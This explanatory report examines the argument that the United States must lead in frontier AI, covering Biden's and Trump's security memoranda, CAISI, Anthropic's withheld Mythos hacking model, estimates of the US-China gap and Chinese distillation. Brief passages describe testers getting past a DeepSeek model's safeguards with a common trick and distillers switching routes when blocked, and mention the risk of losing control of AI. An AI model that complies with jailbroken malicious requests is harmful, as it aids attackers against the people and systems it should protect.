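# The national-interest case for keeping advanced AI in the United States, and the role of government and intelligence agencies

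## What is the argument about, and who is involved?

The national-interest argument is that the United States should build, lead or oversee the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because its security depends on doing so. Officials of both parties make it. Lael Brainard, President Joe Biden's national economic advisor, called American leadership in the most advanced models "vital for our national security in coming years" in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard* (2024). President Donald Trump revoked much of Biden's AI policy but kept this part, promising "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). AI companies use similar language. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which introduced a new model, that "the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

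The argument concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### Three claims in one

People who make the argument often don't distinguish between three claims. The first, leadership, is that the United States should have the most capable AI. The second, location, is that this AI should be trained in the United States. The third, control, is that the US government should have a say over what happens to the AI once it is trained.

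Leadership, location and control are separate, and a country can have any one of them without the other two. Suppose an American company trains the world's best model in a Norwegian data centre and may do whatever it likes with it. The United States then has leadership but not location or control. If the company does its next round of training in Texas, the country gains location, but the government still has no say. If a French rival then overtakes the company while training continues in Texas, the United States keeps location but loses leadership. Congress could establish control without either of the others by requiring a licence for every model sold to Americans, regardless of who trained it or where.

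The reasons for wanting the United States to lead in AI also differ from the reasons for wanting the data centres located there. A general who fears facing better weapons has a reason to want leadership, but needs another reason to care where the data centre is, such as the risk of theft or of a foreign government cutting the power. Anthropic's line about "the US and its allies" is a claim about leadership, and the data centre in Norway would satisfy it.

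American policy has nonetheless tended to bundle the three. The clearest case is NSM-25, a memorandum Biden signed on 24 October 2024. His October 2023 executive order on AI had called for the memorandum, which ran to nearly 40 pages, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) declared that the country must lead the world's development of safe and trustworthy AI. He also wanted it to remain "home to the world's most sophisticated computational facilities". To that end, he told officials to speed up permits for data centres and their power lines, and he made bringing in skilled foreigners a national security priority.

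Biden asked for much less when it came to control. He directed the Commerce Department to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before their release, starting with at least two within 180 days, but only if the companies agreed. The government may have had so little hold over AI because, as Biden noted in the memorandum, the recent advances had come mostly from outside government, unlike radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion, which national security institutions had pioneered.

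Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. It reports that the new memorandum kept the language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped several layers of review before deployment. For Biden, control meant that the government checked what a model could do. Trump wanted those checks too for the systems the government buys, but he also told agencies to make sure that no company could switch off or alter an AI system on which American forces depend.

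### How companies make and offer a frontier model

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, running together in data centres for weeks or months. "Compute" is the usual word for these chips and the computing time they provide. The model starts as a large set of numbers with no useful pattern. The training software has it predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this a huge number of times, over text, computer code and other data. In later stages, the software gives the model tasks and reinforces the answers that score well.

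Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called weights. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies those files has the model without paying to train it. This makes the weights an obvious target for spy services. In NSM-25, Biden instructed the government to guard against the loss of "critical technical artifacts", meaning items that would greatly lower the cost of recreating or using powerful AI.

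Most American frontier developers keep their weights on servers they own or rent and sell access over the internet. A user's question goes to a data centre, where a copy of the model computes the answer and sends it back. Other companies can build the model into their own products through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic, for example, offered the model it announced in April 2026 to approved organisations through its own API and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. After an initial period of free credits, the price was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. A model can be trained in one country and run in another, so where to train frontier models and where to serve users from are separate questions. A company that sells access this way can also refuse a customer or cut one off.

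A developer loses that power if it publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Chinese companies have released several capable open-weight models. NIST, the US standards institute, has published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026.

A rival can also get some of the benefit of a closed model without its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires only ordinary access, or many accounts that look ordinary. NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help companies protect themselves against "malicious distillation attacks".

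The government's oldest legal tool in this area is the export control, a rule that requires a licence to send an item or technology to a foreign country or person. Such rules can cover chips, software and technical knowledge. The law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". This matters for the AI industry, which, as Biden wrote in NSM-25, depends in substantial part on people who moved to the United States from elsewhere.

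### The companies and the agencies

Few companies can afford to train frontier models. The American companies most relevant here are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Microsoft also develops models, and both Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and sell access to other companies' models. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Z.ai.

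On the government side the cast is larger:

- The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, runs the armed forces and buys AI for them. Since September 2025 it has also used the name Department of War, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as a secondary designation.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. NSM-25 gave it the job of testing, in secret, whether AI models could help hackers. Its AI Security Center works with companies.
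- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits spies abroad and analyses foreign intelligence for the president.
- The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA and the CIA. Jay Clayton held the post in late 2026.
- The Commerce Department houses the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces most export controls on commercial technology, and CAISI, which tests AI models.
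- In the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy under Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, do much of the work on AI. The National Security Council coordinates defence and foreign policy across the government.

CAISI has had three names in under three years, which makes older documents confusing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a department statement, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The third name appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests whether their models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also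 compares American models with those of adversaries, and its remit now includes guarding American technology against "burdensome" regulation abroad.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports the change and says that technology executives signed a separate accord at about the same time. In November, the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The new term does not mean that the agencies are dealing with a different technology.

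The people making the decisions also changed. On 4 October, Trump announced a White House "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton also became the administration's "AI czar", which put the head of the country's spy agencies in charge of what DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, called broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions. By mid-October, the force had started work on a 120-day clock and had told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force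 starts work with a 120-day clock*).

CAISI was also moving closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Lutnick had, about six months earlier, invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre. Three of the centre's senior officials would now report to them, according to the same report. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce.

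### Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it would not sell to the public.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April. It attributed the model's hacking ability to its skill at writing and reasoning about computer code. All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider crash a machine or take it over. Finding such a flaw and writing code to exploit it used to require experts, who were scarce. In a few weeks, Anthropic used Mythos to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser, with almost no human guidance.

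One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another old flaw was in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

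Anthropic held the model back because a list of unknown software flaws is as useful to attackers as to the people who fix them, and it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before others had similar tools. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the restricted release a departure from how companies had previously released such models. Anthropic was in discussions with US officials throughout, but it drew up the plan and announced it as its own, so an American company chose who received the most capable hacking model anyone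 had described.

The administration had shown little interest in such choices. Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day, and weeks later Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, from spring 2026, describes Mythos as the first model to cause panic in Washington. By then the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. The Pentagon had recently designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but agencies wanted the company's latest models enough that officials were drafting guidance to get around the designation.

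Hacking probably had this effect because it was already a national security matter. The government attacks foreign networks and defends its own, and it has agencies that can judge a model's skill at both. One company's restraint also couldn't settle anything for long, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos within weeks. Still, the change of mind had limits. Axios, relying largely on unnamed people at the companies and in the White House, reported that the administration still viewed regulation with deep scepticism and beating China as an existential priority. The companies cooperated partly to avoid something stricter. Executive Order 14409, which resulted in June, asks developers to submit to a voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift of federal attention from AI safety, such as giving models human values, towards security against cyberattacks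 and other outside threats.

### Main events, October 2024 to December 2026

- 24 October 2024: Biden signs NSM-25.
- 20 January 2025: Trump rescinds Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.
- February 2025: Vance speaks at the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- June 2025: Lutnick turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- 5 September 2025: Trump gives the Department of Defense the secondary name Department of War.
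- Early 2026: The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public.
- Spring 2026: The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 5 June 2026: Trump issues NSPM-11, which replaces NSM-25.
- June 2026: The administration requires Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.
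- 29 September 2026: Trump makes "Super Intelligence" the federal term for AI.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force and names Clayton AI czar.
- 6 October 2026: Anthropic opens three tiers of access to its advanced cyber capabilities for qualifying security professionals.
- 12 October 2026: The Information reports that three CAISI officials will move to the White House.
- 13 November 2026: The Pentagon renames its AI office the Super Intelligence Office.

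## Why would it matter to American security which country builds the most advanced AI?

To get from the importance of AI to the conclusion that the United States should lead in it, the national-interest argument needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI will add a great deal to a country's power, through its armed forces, its spies or its economy.
2. The country with the best models gains more than a country some months behind, and can use the difference before the other catches up.
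3. If the United States does not lead, China will.
4. A Chinese government with that lead would use it in ways that endanger Americans.
5. Staying ahead costs the United States less, in money and in new dangers, than falling behind would.

The conclusion is that the United States should, for the sake of its security, have the most capable AI.

Few people in this debate doubt that AI will add to national power. The larger disagreement is about what a lead is worth. In *The Race to What?*, a critique of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long. He accepts that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter an attack. But a country can deter an attack without having the most advanced AI, and much of the evidence that the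 United States must lead shows only that falling far behind would be dangerous.

People also disagree about whether China is in the same AI race as the United States. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the strategy never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. But in 2017 China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies have said that they want to build AGI. The dispute over motives matters less than it might seem, because a Chinese model that could break into American power stations would be a danger even if nobody in Beijing had set out to win a race.

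### Military and intelligence advantage

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made the military case in 2021. It was a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. They wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort in future conflicts", and expected states, criminals and terrorists to use AI for cyberattacks and to turn commercial drones into smart weapons.

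Amodei has since made a much stronger claim. He expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two if current trends hold. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagined a nation with 100 million such geniuses assigning 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture, 10 million to intelligence and so on. He wrote that a country three years behind could be in the position of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

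Hacking is the best test of these claims because advanced AI is already affecting it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, considers what would have happened if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first. The Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it and could have got further into American infrastructure. Instead, Mythos went first to defenders, and the developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025.

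Being first matters so much in hacking because a software flaw is most useful to whoever finds it first. An attacker can use it to break in until somebody notices, while a defender can repair it and protect every machine that installs the repair. The attack is also computer code, so the attacker doesn't have to build a factory before using it. A lead of even a few months could therefore be valuable, but the model has to find flaws that rivals cannot, and the country's hackers or defenders need access to it. For defense, the owners of vulnerable machines also have to install the repairs before a rival catches up. They may not have long, since Anthropic's head start with Mythos lasted only weeks.

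Outside hacking, it is harder to turn better models into military power. Drones need factories, minerals, electricity and trained crews. Bauschard asks why people treat the models as decisive and give less attention to these needs, alliances and logistics. Anthropic answers that a government controlling a model with a new skill in targeting or in coordinating swarms of drones could field it "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for software that runs on drones an army already owns, but much less so if the army still has to build them.

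It also matters who puts the models to use, because even the best model doesn't help an army that can't buy it, run it and train people to use it. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, China's models are slightly worse than America's, but China shifts the balance of power by adopting them faster. According to the paper, China's armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Schmidt and Work had the same concern about adoption in the United States. They called the US government "a long way from being 'AI-ready'" and wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to reach that point by 2025.

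### A lead that feeds itself

A lead in AI would be worth far more if it helped the leader pull further ahead, and Anthropic describes how this might happen. A company with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more ways to train better models with the same chips. Once the models are good enough to do AI research, they help build their successors, and better models help more.

Faster AI research could make a lead more valuable without making it any longer. Suppose a single number could measure how capable a model is, and that number doubles every *d* months. A country that follows the same path *T* months behind then has models 2^(−*T*/*d*) times as capable as the leader's. If capability doubles every six months, a country six months behind has models half as capable. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, a country still six months behind has models one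 sixty-fourth as capable.

For the lead to grow in months as well, the leader has to make the same advances faster than the follower does, for example because it has more chips. Its discoveries must also not reach the follower, and progress must not hit a limit that lets the follower catch up. Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese models partly to distillation and to chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or use abroad, both of which would also let a follower share in the gains from faster research. If these conditions hold, a modest lead today could become a very large one. Anthropic believes that policy could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

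Under Biden, according to Transformer, many in Washington's policy circles came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever got there first a "decisive strategic advantage", or lasting dominance. Anthropic rejects part of this view, warning in its paper that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Trump's advisers have been divided. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His dismissal now looks mistaken. By September 2026, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, and that companies had to slow down.

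Amodei's call for a slower pace exposes a difficulty with this part of the argument. A lead is worth more as AI becomes more powerful, but AI may also become harder for anyone to control. Bauschard asks why, if AI can sweep aside every other source of national strength, we should assume that the United States will still control it. Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* had already called a strategy of winning the race to AGI "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests". Amodei lists losing control of AI among the risks, but also thinks that refusing to build it "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

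### Dependence on a supplier

A country that relies on foreign technology can lose access to it in a crisis. In 2021, Schmidt and Work raised this concern about chips. A single plant in Taiwan made the vast majority of the most advanced ones, and only 110 miles of water separated it from China. They suggested that the government spend perhaps $35 billion to revive chip production at home. Leading in AI models doesn't end this dependence, since an American company can train the world's best model on Taiwanese chips.

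The danger comes mainly from AI models that users reach over the internet, because Beijing could order a Chinese company to cut off an American hospital's access. Open-weight models don't carry that risk, but according to Anthropic's paper, Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models to themselves.

Dependence threatens American security, then, only when a foreign supplier can cut off something important that has no good replacement. The remedy is a capable supplier at home or in a friendly country, even if it isn't the best in the world. Dependence is therefore a good reason to keep an American AI industry, but a weaker reason to insist that it lead.

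A country can also gain influence when others depend on its AI, and American officials would like the United States to have that influence. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". It calls for American AI to be the "gold standard" everywhere, with allies building on it. Anthropic fears that Huawei and Alibaba will fill poorer countries with cheap data centres, giving Beijing influence over those markets. Both arguments assume that relying on a foreign country's AI gives that country influence, so a French or Indian official could use either as a reason to buy less from both the United States and China.

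By 2026, the US government was also worried about American suppliers. Trump complained in NSPM-11 that earlier administrations had "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors". An army that relies on one company's model is vulnerable if the company withdraws it, even if the company is American. American leadership in AI doesn't remove that risk, which is one reason officials moved from wanting the best AI to wanting influence over it.

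### Whose law and politics

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known version of the argument from values in the Washington Post in July 2024. He wrote that the world could have an AI that the United States and its allies develop and share, or one that authoritarian governments use to "cement and expand their power", and that there is "no third option". He warned that such governments could force companies to hand over their users' data and could build new cyberweapons. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, reports that he wanted better security to protect the lead, many more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms.

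In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a more detailed plan, in which an alliance of democracies, which he called an "entente", would build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Transformer describes it as a carrot-and-stick plan in which authoritarian countries could either become democracies and share in AI's economic benefits or face a stronger military. Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomed the plan as a peaceful one in which AI would also defeat censorship and help Chinese people bring about reform themselves.

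By June 2026, Amodei had developed the idea into a proposal for something closer to a treaty organisation. Coalition members would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend each other, and would have to reject AI-powered repression. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally every country eventually would.

This route requires a country's politics to influence the models its companies build, and that influence to remain when people elsewhere use them. Some evidence suggests that the country of origin makes a difference. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The difference may reflect how much work the companies put into safeguards more than it reflects Chinese politics,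 but governments can require that work.

Anthropic's other main example is weaker. China's security agencies built a vast surveillance system in Xinjiang with facial recognition and biometric data, years before models like Mythos existed. They didn't need to lead the world in AI, and an American lead wouldn't have stopped them. Better AI could make repression cheaper and more thorough, as Anthropic argues, and China could sell the tools abroad. But making this a matter of American security rather than human rights also requires showing that a more repressive China would be more dangerous to other countries.

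The argument also assumes that the United States will use AI better than China would. Amodei doesn't take this for granted. He warns that a government could use an automated drone army against its own people, and he wants Congress to ban fully autonomous weapons at home. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* covers an earlier essay in which he ruled out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. A writer in the magazine Current Affairs found his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", given who commands the American armed forces. One can think China's government is much worse and still accept part of this criticism, because how democratically American-made AI is used depends on the laws that govern it.

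American leaders don't agree on which values to protect, either. Biden wanted the country to lead in "safe" and "trustworthy" AI. Trump's Action Plan directed NIST to remove misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guide to AI risks, and called for models free of "top-down ideological bias".

### From Biden to Trump

Both presidents wanted the United States to lead in AI, but they disagreed about what that leadership was for and how to keep it. Biden's officials concentrated on holding China back, and in October 2022 they restricted its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. They also treated safety as part of leadership, on the theory that other countries would follow the one that built AI responsibly.

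Trump's officials saw the rules themselves as a threat to America's lead. The White House's Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It compares this to the space race and promises to remove "bureaucratic red tape". It also encourages open-weight models, arguing that they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

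Winning began to mean market share as well as better models. Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. This was hard to reconcile with the Action Plan's chapter on tightening chip controls. Amodei rejects the commercial view. In his June 2026 essay, he complained that people were treating AI as a tool of trade policy when it would reset "the whole game board", as nuclear weapons had.

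The White House addressed security risks again in two documents from June 2026. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that followed Mythos, Trump acknowledged that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also raises "new national security considerations". The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, still contrasted his approach with Biden's "top-down" regulation.

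Three days later, NSPM-11 set the goal of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which is more demanding than leadership. "Decisive" means that the lead must be big enough to settle a conflict, and "enduring" means that it must last, but Trump gave no number for either and no way to measure them. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge*, a defence of the memorandum, warns that delays of months can turn into disadvantages of years. This repeats the second premise without giving evidence for it. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the administration also boasted of ensuring that the frontier of AI "is built here at home", but the case for an advantage over adversaries doesn't require AI to be built in any particular place.

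### Who gains from the argument?

Many of the people who warn about China have something to sell. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper ad telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Altman reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials later decided that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer, which collected these cases, also reports that OpenAI's 2025 submission to the government on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits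 on training data.

Altman's 2024 essay drew the same suspicion. The Center for AI Policy's *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) dismissed his agenda as mostly a request for government money, with no concrete safety proposals. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* said the essay hinted that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. In its May 2026 paper, it asked for tighter chip controls, a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and help with selling American AI abroad. The first two would hurt its Chinese competitors, and the third would bring it customers. A slowdown is also easier for a leading company to recommend. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's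 company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

None of this makes the argument false, and claims from an interested party can still be checked. Mythos found software flaws that the software's maintainers then repaired, so the flaws were real whatever Anthropic stood to gain from announcing them. A company is also somewhat more credible when it asks for rules that would bind it. In June 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release, which could cost Anthropic a great deal. Critics reply that strict rules can protect a rich company from smaller rivals. The critics have ties to AI companies too. Transformer discloses that its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

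The objection is more useful as a reason to check each policy separately, because companies that agree that China is a danger draw opposite conclusions about what to do. Anthropic, which sells no chips, wants tighter controls on them. Nvidia, which sells most of the advanced ones, calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". At least one of them must be wrong about what security requires, and knowing that China is a danger isn't enough to tell which.

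The argument for lighter rules has the same gap. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". To support that claim, they would have had to show that the tests would slow American companies enough to erase their advantage. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a ten-to-one American advantage in computing power and roughly estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2%.

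## How large is the American lead, and does defending it make the country safer?

Safety tests take time, so whether the United States can run them without losing its lead depends partly on how large that lead is. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to seven months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary with which skills researchers test and how they calculate the gap.

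### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developers don't release. This also roughly compares China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high as the best open-weight model. He used the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis produces to score models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points, while the overall leader was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

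Raschka's number measures the age of Kimi's abilities, not how long Moonshot will need to get from 337 points to 368. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The gap was 52 days on 23 October, when customers could first use the model over the internet (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Six weeks after the online release, the gap had reached 93 days just because time had passed.

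An average over many months is steadier. *Open-weight models*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, put the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and at four months for the first part of 2026. On Epoch's general index of ability, four months corresponded to 8 points, about the difference Epoch measured between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap in hacking is longer, at six to seven months. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry measured it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. When Epoch made the comparison in October, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, and the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3's score falls between those of GPT-5.4, from March (157), and GPT-5.5, from April (162), but they warn that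 some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result from its own hacking tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

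The size of the measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, or on similar ones, so public scores can overstate the model's ability. If Chinese developers do this more than American ones, the three-month estimate of the American lead is too low.

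Other measures make the gap look smaller. Artificial Analysis has a second index, whose tests change from version to version, and Willison reports that in October it put Kimi K3.1 Pro only three points behind the leader and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Changing the tests makes it harder to compare years, but a test that separated the best models in 2023 may be too easy to separate them now. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore used different benchmarks for different eras.

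All these comparisons omit models that only their developers have used. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, and points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Whether an unreleased model should count depends on why one cares about the lead. If the government can use the model to find flaws in foreign networks, it adds to American power immediately, but it does nothing for the economy until the company releases it.

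A gap in months also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so the true ratio of computing power available to the two countries is somewhat below seven to one. That is still a much bigger advantage than three months suggests. A country with several times the computing power can run more copies of its models to work on software flaws or drug design.

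### How the lead leaks

A follower can catch up without making its own discoveries. The cheapest way is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes an example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's models. OpenAI's computers did the computationally intensive reasoning once, and the researchers could then reuse the results as often as they liked.

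American agencies believe that Chinese companies distill American models on an enormous scale. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a public warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies say that the companies buy access from resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide the origin of requests. They also say that teams of developers share premium subscriptions, and that their software switches to another route when an American company blocks one. The agencies advised American companies to share intelligence about suspicious accounts, and suggested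 subtly altering the answers those accounts receive to make the stolen data less valuable.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. A list of the models that a company copied doesn't show how much of its progress came from copying, and the advisory's dates for DeepSeek conflict with the models' release dates. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but then the period they give is wrong.

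Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) cites Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences. But Moonshot could have trained it partly on data gathered before then. 佘 concedes that Chinese companies released nothing very impressive for two months after the defences went up, which made many people suspicious.

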